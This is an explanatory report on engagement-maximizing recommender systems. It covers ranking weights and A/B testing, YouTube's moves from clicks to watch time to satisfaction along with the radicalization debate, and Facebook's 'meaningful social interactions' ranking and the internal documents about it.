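# Engagement-maximizing recommender systems: backlash, regulation and market dominance

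## How engagement ranking works, and what would count as punishment or reward

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the content each user of an online service sees. Recommender systems produce Facebook's feed, YouTube's home page, TikTok's For You page and the timeline of X, formerly Twitter. Most of these systems are engagement-maximizing, which means they rank content mainly by how much engagement they predict it will produce. Engagement is measured user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time.

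The technique is older than social media. Amazon introduced the first widely known recommender system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Social media companies adopted it only in the 2010s. Before that, feeds mostly showed posts from friends and followed accounts, roughly newest first. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) date the switch to ranking by predicted engagement to 2016 at Instagram and Twitter and 2021 at Reddit. Their paper came out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, so much of it rests on the experience of people who build feeds. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported an average of 3.60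 billion daily users across its apps in June 2026.

The companies behind these feeds have since faced scandals, advertiser boycotts, lawsuits over harm to young people, and new laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their services. They have also grown enormously. Aggressive engagement ranking could have helped the companies more than it hurt them even if the feeds did a great deal of harm to others. Whether it did matters outside social media too, because a feed ranker is the nearest thing so far to an AI system that maximizes a measurable target across billions of people. Its commercial record is some evidence about what happens to firms that deploy such systems.

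### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

When someone opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. X gathers a few thousand, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the ranking code that X published in August 2026. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest, called unconnected content, come from accounts the user does not follow and is not friends with. X ranks both kinds together.

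A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each candidate. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists predictions as narrow as whether a user will click "Show more", along with the signals behind them, such as how often the user has engaged with sports content in the past 30 days. Narayanan explains that most platforms rely on the same basic idea of looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts.

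The system multiplies each predicted chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

This sum is the ranking score, and the post with the highest score goes to the top. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, and people at the company set the weights.

The weights matter a great deal. In an invented example, a user might see a friend's holiday photo, a guide to repairing a bicycle or a political argument. One set of weights gives a like, a comment and a share 1 point each, while a second gives a like 1 point, a comment 10 and a share 5.

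| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 10, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Repair guide | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Political argument | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

With equal weights, the photo comes first and the argument last. The second set of weights reverses the order, although the user, the posts and the predictions are the same. Weights can also be negative. If the model predicts a 2% chance that this user will hide the argument, and hiding has a weight of −50, the argument's score drops by one point to 0.15 and it ranks last again.

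Real weights are at least as uneven. X released its code on 13 August 2026 so that people could "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach", according to a company statement quoted in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). Social Media Today listed the weights a week later: a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, while a block has −31 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will take that action, and the weights do not depend on how many people have already liked or reported the post. Many readers therefore made a mistake when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large for the prediction to affect the score at all.

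Platforms then adjust the summed score. X multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75, and cuts a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score. Cunningham and colleagues say that a full ranking system often has hundreds of extra terms. "Engagement-maximizing" therefore describes the main component of the ranking, and no large platform uses the sum alone.

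Companies change the weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that Twitter revised its published weights soon after releasing them in 2023. More recently, Stanford researcher Ziv Epstein and co-authors found that X's feed put engagement above everything else, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that the prediction of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", since angry replies led the system to show people more of the same. In July 2026, with the stated aim of reducing ragebait, X raised the weight on replies to friends' posts. In the code, the weight goes from 5 to 20 for original posts when the two users follow each other. Bier said ragebait fell by an order of magnitude as a result,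 while the reporter for Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) had noticed no such fall in their own feed, but neither account is a measurement.

### How A/B tests choose what survives

Engineers have no theory for deciding whether a comment should count ten times as much as a like. Cunningham and colleagues describe finding the weights that best retain users as a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution. Records of past behaviour don't separate the effect of the feed from differences between users, and experiments can test only a small part of the possible combinations of weights.

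Companies try out changes with A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen users a changed version of the product and compare them with the rest. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the change. Tests used to decide whether to launch a change usually run for one or two weeks. Teams may also have six- to twelve-month goals, which they measure against a "holdout" group that has not received the new features.

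Small gains accumulate under this procedure. Suppose a new ranking weight raises average use from 30 minutes a day to 30 minutes and 9 seconds, a 0.5% increase that no user would notice. Twenty such changes would add more than 10% if their effects compound. Use can grow this way without anyone at the company setting out to build a compulsive product, as long as changes that raise average use are more likely to ship than changes that lower it.

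The total effect of ranking is large. Twitter has kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. In a 2018 test at Facebook, a partly chronological feed reduced time spent by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. Cunningham and colleagues report both results. Both tests compare a simpler feed with the complete ranking system, including its quality filters and other terms, so they don't fully isolate the effect of engagement prediction.

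Short tests can also show a gain in use when the long-term effect is a loss. Facebook found that sending more notifications increased use at first but reduced it over a year. It also removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, and removing the terms against clickbait and pages built to carry ads had the biggest effect. Those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than everyone else after two years. A company that runs long enough tests can therefore learn, without a regulator, that pursuing the crudest kinds of engagement drives people away.

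An A/B test cannot detect backlash, even in principle. Narayanan describes a user who enjoys an app but quits after reading about its effects on other people. That user is as likely to be in the control group as in the group with the new ranking, so quitting doesn't change the expected difference between the groups. A test also misses the effect of a fine or a boycott, because it hits the whole company at once. Executives can use their judgment to account for these risks, and Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers and regulators among the reasons platforms give weight to quality. But executives can get a measurement of a half-percent gain within two weeks, and they have no such measurement for the risk of a lawsuit six years away.

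### From engagement to advertising revenue

Most large feeds make money by showing ads among the posts. Ad revenue is the number of ads shown, called impressions, times the average price of an ad. A longer visit leaves room for more ads and produces more records of behaviour, which improve later predictions. Narayanan explains that companies rank by engagement instead of directly by revenue because engagement gives feedback on every post, while revenue and loyalty give no usable signal about which post to show one person at one moment.

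In the third quarter of 2025, Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier, at prices 10% higher, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta posts $51.24 bn revenue in Q3* (2025). Together, those increases would raise revenue by about 25%, and advertising revenue rose 26%, to $50.08 billion. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that better recommendations were lifting engagement, with time spent on Facebook up 5%. The extra time explains only some of the additional ads, since Meta (2025) also reported 8% more daily users. Ad prices depend on what advertisers will pay and how well Meta targets the ads, and the order of posts in a feed has at most an indirect influence on either.

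Revenue can also rise while profit falls. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's revenue grew 28%, to $60.80 billion, but its operating income fell 8% because costs rose 55%.

### Self-limiting or self-reinforcing

Aggressive optimization is self-limiting if its penalties eventually outweigh its gains to the company. In that case, users tire of the product or advertisers and courts make the practice expensive, and the firms that pushed hardest fall behind more careful ones. Aggressive optimization is self-reinforcing if its gains outlast its penalties and push rivals to copy it. Unilateral restraint, where one platform gives up some engagement while its rivals do not, then mostly results in users moving to those rivals. Mixed results are also possible. A practice might be profitable only for the first company to adopt it, or for every company until a law stops them all together.

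A rough calculation shows what the answer turns on. Optimization pays when

yearly gain × years enjoyed > probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose a more aggressive ranking earns a company an extra $2 billion in profit a year, and regulators take five years to stop it. The company gains $10 billion. If it has a 40% chance of a $15 billion penalty, the expected penalty is $6 billion, so the company comes out $4 billion ahead on average even though the penalty is larger than the gain. The chance of the penalty would have to exceed two thirds to deter the company. Faster enforcement would also work, because after two years the gain would be only $4 billion, less than the expected penalty.

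This calculation leaves out two factors that favour optimizing for engagement. The company may keep the users it gained even after it pays the penalty. And if rivals are optimizing anyway, a company that holds back loses users to them, so the true yearly gain from optimizing is larger than $2 billion. However, a penalty can also include a forced change to the product, which could cost the company more than any fine.

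### Four questions for every case

The same questions apply to each company or episode:

1. What did the company gain, in users, time spent or revenue, and how good is the evidence that ranking produced it?
2. What did the company pay, and when? A settlement ten years after a ranking change is a different deterrent from an advertiser leaving the same week.
3. Was the penalty for the optimization itself, or for something else, such as a breach of privacy, foreign ownership or unlawful content?
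4. What did rivals do: copy the practice, avoid it, or wait?

The reason for a penalty is the easiest thing to get wrong, because large platforms are penalized for many things. One test is whether a company that showed posts chronologically would have received the same penalty. Such a company would probably still have been fined for mishandling personal data, but it would not have faced a judgment over a feed that kept teenagers scrolling. Some cases are less clear, such as when advertisers object to extremist videos that a recommender system has helped people find.

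Only companies that survived have a long enough history to study. A start-up that drove its users away by chasing engagement too crudely would have closed without a scandal or a court case, and few people would remember it. Leaving such firms out makes optimizing for engagement look safer than it was. The penalties make it look riskier, because regulators and plaintiffs go after the largest platforms. The famous cases are therefore weak evidence of the risk to a small one.

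Growth after a ranking change does not prove that the change caused it. A platform's audience can also grow because more people buy smartphones or because it opens in new countries, and chief executives have a reason to credit the algorithm on investor calls. Randomized tests are much better evidence, but the tests of chronological feeds measured only the people viewing posts, not how creators responded or what happened to users' friends. None of them could show how a platform would have fared if its competitors had also held back from engagement ranking.

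## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to viewer satisfaction

Google's YouTube started building a recommender system in 2008. At first the system showed everyone the same page of popular videos, and most viewing began with a search or a shared link, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 company account by Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who ran the system. By 2011 his team was using machine learning to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply.

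The extra views were a poor sign that people were finding what they wanted, because the system counted every click as a success. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, a 2015 interview, Goodrow described a user looking for footage of a fight. The user clicks on a picture of a punch, gets a man in his living room talking about the fight, and then tries another clip, and another.

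On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time, the total time users spend viewing videos, the deciding factor in its recommendations. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%, and creators who relied on misleading titles complained. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, its announcement that August, YouTube explained that it now favoured videos that lengthened the viewer's whole visit, including whatever they watched next. It extended the change to search results later that year, Adweek reported in *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

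Accounts differ on how the change first affected total viewing time. YouTube announced that it rose immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* (2012) reports that views and total time both fell, while the average view lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. A 20% fall in views and a 17% longer average view would leave total time about 7% lower, so Softpedia's account is at least possible for the first weeks, though any drop in total time did not last.

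### A billion hours a day

In the autumn of 2012 YouTube's managers set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Reaching it would require roughly a tenfold increase and bring YouTube viewing to about a fifth of the time people spent watching television, according to Efrati in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*. Viewers were then watching a little over 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day.

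YouTube reached its goal in October 2016, two months early, according to Shortform's summary of *Measure What Matters*, a management book by the investor John Doerr. Goodrow announced the milestone the following year in *You know what's cool?*. Shortform adds that in 2016 the team made about 150 changes that each raised watch time by 0.2%. If those gains compound, they total about 35%.

It is hard to say how much of the growth came from the ranking, because smartphones spread quickly in the same years. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Explains* attributes 70% of viewing time to recommendations, but without a recommendation, a viewer might have searched for a video instead. Efrati's article mainly reported that revenue was behind forecasts, so watch time did not turn into money as fast as YouTube had hoped.

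### How the system predicts watch time and satisfaction

Google's engineers have published an unusual amount about how YouTube's recommender works. Like X's system, it gathers candidates before ranking them. Several candidate generators pick a few hundred videos from a huge collection.

Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described how a neural network can rank by watch time even though it learns from clicks. Each showing of a video is one training example. A showing without a click counts once, and a showing with a click counts in proportion to the time the user then watched. If YouTube shows a video N times and gets k clicks, with viewing time Tᵢ after click i, the model learns the odds

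odds = Σ Tᵢ / (N − k)

Clicks are rare, so N − k, the number of showings without a click, is close to N, the total number of showings, and the odds are close to the average viewing time per showing. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. A misleading clip gets 100 clicks, but people leave after half a minute, for a total of 50 minutes. A clip of match highlights gets 40 clicks of 6 minutes each, or 240 minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading clip first, but its odds are 50/900, or about 0.06, compared with 240/960, or 0.25, for the highlights, so ranking by expected watch time puts the highlights first.

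Years after YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks, Wilson's *Clickbait Works!* found that the share of people who click on a new video when they see it was by far the best predictor of its views. This may be because a video still needs clicks to earn any watch time.

Covington and Adams measured the ranking model's gain on past data. They paired each video a user had clicked with one from the same page that the user had not clicked, then calculated the share of watch time that belonged to pairs the model put in the wrong order. That share was 41.6% for a model with no hidden layers and 34.6% for their largest network.

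By then YouTube was already adding another objective, viewer satisfaction. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed the algorithm in 2016 to focus on it. Goodrow explained that people regret some of what they watch, and gave the example of his own late nights watching random videos. YouTube asks a sample of viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer a survey, so a model trained on the answers predicts how everyone else would have rated the videos. The team withholds some answers from the training data to check those predictions.

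*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube model that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. The model combines these predictions by weighted multiplication, using weights that engineers set by hand, whereas X adds its predictions together. Training one network on goals that sometimes conflict can make it worse at each of them, so the team built the network from several smaller "expert" networks and used a different mix of them for each goal.

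In a live test, the version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey satisfaction by 3.07%, compared with a smaller conventional network. A conventional network of the same size as the new one raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%, so more than half of the improvement in satisfaction came from size alone. Because both measures rose, the test gives little evidence of what YouTube would do if it had to choose between them.

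In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), Chen, Beutel and colleagues trained one of YouTube's candidate generators with reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward covered the user's activity over the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation, not just the next video, and was zero if the user didn't click.

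The main obstacle was that the system had to learn from records of what earlier versions had recommended. Chen and colleagues illustrated the problem with ten imaginary videos, worth 1 to 10 points, and an old system that mostly showed the worst ones. A learner that ignores this skew ends up recommending each video in proportion to its value times how often the old system showed it, so it would pick the best video only 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst. Their correction gives more weight to successful recommendations that the old system rarely made, and the learner then learns to pick the best video.

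On YouTube itself, the correction nearly tripled the share of recommendations from outside the most recommended videos but did not significantly change viewing time. A further adjustment, which accounted for the site showing a page of videos rather than just one, raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these results can't be added up because each improvement became the baseline for the next.

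Chen and colleagues called their aim long-term user satisfaction, but they focused on viewing time. When the correction left viewing time flat and raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, they took that as a sign of more enjoyment. In 2011 Goodrow's team had come to see a similar pattern, more clicks without more viewing, as a sign of frustration. A horizon of 4 to 10 hours can also capture an evening's viewing, but it is too short to distinguish someone who gives up the site after a bad year from other users.

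YouTube never stopped measuring engagement. In April 2019 Fortune reported that the company had two new internal measures, "quality watch time" and total time on the site. The Mozilla Foundation, a critic of the company, concluded from the 2019 engineering paper and other evidence that YouTube still put engagement before people's well-being. In 2025 clicks and watch time were still important alongside surveys, according to Search Engine Journal's report of an interview with YouTube's Todd Beaupré.

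### Fewer recommendations of borderline videos

Some viewers are delighted with false videos, a weakness of surveys that better prediction can't fix. Goodrow acknowledged that a person may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but wrote that YouTube still did not want to recommend it. In January 2019, YouTube announced in *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube* that it would recommend less "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules but doesn't. Its examples were fake miracle cures, flat-earth videos and blatantly false claims about the 11 September 2001 attacks.

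Human evaluators rate a sample of videos against public guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each, and a model learns to imitate their ratings across the site. The videos stay available in search, and subscribers to a channel may still get them as recommendations.

By June 2019 the time Americans spent watching borderline videos through recommendations had fallen by more than 50%, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*. In December YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* put the fall at 70%, after more than 30 changes. The 70% figure compares four weeks in September and October with January. It covers only recommendations from channels the viewer does not subscribe to, and YouTube decided which videos were borderline.

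The company lost very little watch time from the change. Borderline videos and harmful misinformation made up a fraction of 1% of American viewing, a smaller share than meditation videos. Suppose the share was 0.5% and half of it came from unconnected recommendations. Cutting that half by 70% would remove 0.175% of all watch time, even if people watched nothing in its place. That is less than the effect of any one of the 150 tweaks of 2016.

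YouTube may even have gained from demoting such videos. When it demoted salacious and tabloid videos, a practice it began in 2015, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with no limits. Borderline videos also earned little, because YouTube's advertising rules excluded many of them and advertisers often opted out of the rest.

### The dispute over radicalization

YouTube made the 2019 change during a debate about whether its recommendations were turning people into extremists. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the site "the great radicalizer" and suggested that it promoted ever more extreme videos because they held people's attention. A year later the journalist Kevin Roose described one young man's path into far-right videos in "The making of a YouTube radical".

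*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro et al., 2019) supplied the main early data. The study compared mainstream media channels with three communities: the contrarian "intellectual dark web", the more provocative alt-lite and the white-nationalist alt-right. In more than 72 million comments, it found many users who had started on the milder channels and later commented on alt-right ones. It also collected over 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from the intellectual dark web, but alt-right videos could be reached only through channel recommendations. The comments are good evidence that people moved between communities, but not that recommendations caused the move. The recommendations were collected by a crawler with no viewing history, so they were not the ones a real user would have seen.

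Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) concluded the opposite, that the algorithm favoured mainstream media over fringe channels. Their audit was similarly limited because it also did not use real users' histories.

Browsing records avoid this problem. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) followed more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, and about three quarters of that period came before the borderline change. Most viewers of extreme videos arrived directly or through links on other sites, according to the review of the dispute in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026). Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) combined survey answers with browsing records from 1,181 people in 2020. A small group who already scored high on racial or gender resentment did most of the extremist viewing, largely through subscriptions and outside links.

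These studies don't show what the same people would have watched without the algorithm. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) tests this with bots on more than 150 Google accounts. The bots first played videos from real people's viewing histories. Some then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always taking a recommended video. The bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos on average than those that copied people's choices, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisans. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos. This is the best evidence on cause, but it covers only the system after 2019, so it can't rule out that the earlier system made viewing more partisan.

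An average can also hide a rare harm. YouTube had 1.9 billion monthly users in 2019, according to Zhao and colleagues. If recommendations had pushed one in a thousand of them towards extremism, that would have been 1.9 million people, but a sample of 1,181 users would include only about one. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* therefore starts with participants whose views became more extreme and works back to what they watched, which is a better way to look for a rare effect.

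The newest audit gives new support to part of the original worry. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) covers France's 2022 presidential campaign, with more than 12,000 automated sessions. Each session began with an empty profile in YouTube's national news section, and autoplay chose four more videos. The recommendations drifted from established news outlets towards the political extremes, three years after the borderline change and in a section where YouTube says it gives priority to authoritative sources. The bots had no preferences that could explain the drift, but they only recorded what autoplay offered. A real viewer might have stopped or chosen something else.

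On balance, the claim that YouTube's algorithm radicalized ordinary viewers on a large scale has held up poorly. The algorithm may still have had a smaller effect on a few people or in particular parts of the site.

### Restraint, or a better way to maximize

YouTube has grown throughout. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported YouTube advertising revenue of $15.1 billion for 2019 and $36.1 billion for 2024. For 2025 it reported more than $60 billion from advertising and subscriptions combined. YouTube has paid creators over $100 billion in the past four years and has more than 3 million of them in its partner programme, according to RedShark News (2026). From February 2027, new creators of longer videos will need 8,000 hours of viewing in a year to join, twice the present requirement, so getting paid still depends on watch time.

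YouTube's 2012 switch to watch time reduced views but increased viewing time, and longer viewing meant more ads, as Business Insider pointed out. A company that cared only about revenue over several years would have made the same change, so the switch was not an act of restraint. It did take some courage, because rivals were not making the same change. In 2015 Facebook was still promoting its video service by the number of views and counted a view after three seconds, which made YouTube look weaker on the figure that the press compared.

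Satisfaction surveys are harder to classify. Viewers who regret the time they spent watching may eventually leave, so a company trying to maximize long-term viewing would also want to know about regret. Clear evidence of restraint would be a change that YouTube made despite expecting it to lower viewing permanently. The closest example is in Shortform's summary, which says the team sacrificed watch time for better videos a few times, but only after calculating how much it would lose.

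With borderline videos, YouTube did overrule its own measures of what people enjoyed. But it also had commercial reasons. Advertisers had boycotted the site over extremist videos two years earlier, and Goodrow listed advertisers, the press and policymakers among those whose trust borderline content damaged. By the earlier calculation, the yearly gain from recommending these videos was close to zero, so even a small expected penalty was enough to make YouTube stop. The case is much weaker evidence of how YouTube would treat engagement that brings in a lot of viewing, such as the hours teenagers spend on the site, which later figured in a Los Angeles verdict against the company. Giving up those hours would reduce watch time by far more than 0.2%.

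## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking and its scandals

YouTube had switched from maximizing clicks to maximizing viewing time. In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to get more comments and shares, accepting some loss of viewing time. Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing his product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact more with friends and family. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

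Much of what outsiders know about MSI comes from Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who gave Congress thousands of internal documents in 2021. In a Wall Street Journal investigation that year, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz used these documents to reconstruct how the new ranking worked and what the staff thought of it.

### Thirty points for a comment

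Facebook measured the success of the change with a point system:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

A multiplier then adjusted the points according to whether the interaction was between friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook ordered the feed to maximize these points.

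Before any multiplier, a photo with 60 likes and two significant comments earns 120 points, while a post with 10 likes and 15 significant comments earns 460. The post's score is the same whether the commenters are congratulating someone or insulting each other.

The ranking also included a term called "downstream MSI", which moved a post up a user's feed if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A user could therefore see a post partly because strangers several shares away were likely to react to it.

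Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook had made emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" worth five likes in 2017, slightly before it introduced the other weights. One employee warned at the time that the feed could end up with more controversial posts than agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

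To find out what people considered meaningful, Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they valued giving and receiving, and used the answers to adjust the weights, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT, a Californian television station. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. That finding supports the multipliers for closeness much better than it supports counting a comment as thirty likes.

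### Well-being or falling engagement

Zuckerberg publicly justified the change with research on well-being. He argued that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to those they knew, and he expected the change to reduce time spent on Facebook.

According to the internal documents, Facebook also changed its ranking because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Some at the company feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how Facebook quickly settled on the new metric that December in response to the decline. Facebook's researchers never fully explained the decline, but they concluded that video and other professional content had probably crowded out posts by ordinary people.

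These two accounts are compatible. Passive video is at fault in both, and an employee in an internal training video gave both reasons: an "ethical duty" to users and the risk that people would leave an app that was bad for them. Zuckerberg also acknowledged the commercial side, though he said much less about the fall in engagement. In a post quoted in WBGO's *We're Spending Less Time On Facebook, And Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great*, he wrote that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than time spent watching video, because people put up with ads to see something they care about.

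Facebook's response when well-being and engagement conflicted suggests that engagement came first. In the summer of 2018 its data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, many of whom felt that their feeds had got worse. Tests that August showed that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Facebook kept the ranking. If its main concern had been well-being, it would have responded to the surveys by at least reducing the weight on comments and reshares.

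### The 50 million hours

On 31 January 2018, Zuckerberg said that the company had reduced time spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about 5%. This is the best-known figure for what Facebook sacrificed, but the drop came in the last quarter of 2017, after changes to video recommendations among other things, and before the main overhaul in January. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) mistakenly attributed the drop to the January overhaul. The two are easy to confuse because Facebook announced them within three weeks of each other.

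Fifty million hours was only about two minutes for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users. If that was 5% of the total, people had been spending about a billion hours a day on Facebook, the amount YouTube had just spent four years trying to reach.

Zuckerberg's changes may not account for all of those two minutes. Audience measurements from Nielsen and Comscore both showed that Americans were already spending less time on the site, according to Nieman Lab's *Is Facebook celebrating time better spent, or time spent elsewhere?* (2018). In the same quarter, Facebook's daily users in the United States and Canada fell for the first time, from 185 million to 184 million. An analyst quoted by Nieman Lab suggested that the company was responding to a decline it had already seen.

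Whatever the cause, the drop in time spent did little damage to the business. Quarterly revenue rose 47% from a year earlier, to $12.97 billion. Facebook's shares fell 4% on the news, then recovered to end after-hours trading up 1.3%.

Time spent fell again after the January overhaul, as Facebook had predicted. The company accepted the loss because it expected more frequent visits and more conversation to be worth more to the business, much as YouTube had let one measure fall to improve a more important one when it switched to watch time. Much of the harm fell on publishers. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic was 13% lower than in the previous six months, Breitbart's was 46% lower, and that of Topix, a site for local community forums, was 53% lower.

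### "You use what works"

That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to a senior Facebook official about what the new ranking rewarded. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

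In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team said it had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They told the researchers that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works." Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

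No survey of users could have shown how publishers and parties would respond to the ranking. The survey asked people what they valued in the conversations they were already having, before anyone knew that a comment would count as much as thirty likes. Once publishers and parties worked out what spread, they produced more of it, and comments became a worse sign of meaningful conversation than when Facebook chose the weights. MSI was a proxy objective, a measurable target that stood in for what Facebook wanted, and people whose reach depended on it found the easiest way to score.

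Peretti had an obvious interest in blaming the ranking, since it had cut his traffic. The parties' complaints are harder to dismiss because they came from several countries and the parties were admitting to behaviour they weren't proud of. But the complaints still only show what people believed about an algorithm they couldn't see. Data from outside the company are consistent with them but don't establish the cause. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019) describes figures from the tracking firm NewsWhip showing that engagement in early 2019 was 50% above 2018 and about 10% above 2017. "Angry" was the top reaction to political content, for pages on both the left and the right. Nieman Lab acknowledged that divisive stories might have done well that year under any ranking. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing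 for decades before the company existed.

The angry emoji has probably received too much of the blame. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, correctly objected that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts overall. But a party choosing between an attack and a policy announcement cares how many points each will earn, and the popularity of "love" on wedding photos doesn't affect that. Comments were the bigger problem. One significant comment was worth six angry emojis, so starting an argument earned many more points than merely annoying people.

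A former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, explained in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that the company's internal posting culture makes the leaked documents easy to misread. A worried memo shows that somebody was worried and had evidence worth writing up, but not that the company as a whole had reached the same conclusion. Staff also argued the other side. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, quote a May 2018 presentation in which an employee asked whether ranking was good at all and answered "Probably", adding that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous at Facebook".

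### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Facebook researchers had noticed that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist at the company proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. Other staff later focused on changing a specific part of the ranking formula, downstream MSI.

In early tests, reducing the downstream term for civic and health posts helped reduce the spread of false content. These tests are better evidence against the ranking than any of the complaints, because Facebook changed one part of the formula and measured the effect. It made the change for both categories in spring 2020, and was also making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

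A leaked plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, shows how staff meant to compare the possible remedies. They would test three limits for a month in most of the countries that Facebook considered most at risk of violence, applying each to a different 1% of users. The first would slow reshares, the second would restrict how far reshares could spread, and the third would remove the downstream term for shares. Another 1% would keep the ordinary feed. The plan excluded the United States and reserved these measures for crises.

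In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, asked Zuckerberg to extend the removal beyond civic and health posts. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The proposal was supposed to reduce the comments and shares that people made because a post was false or enraging. Those counted towards MSI like any others, so the better the proposal worked, the more likely it was to fail a test based on the measure that staff thought was faulty and wanted to correct.

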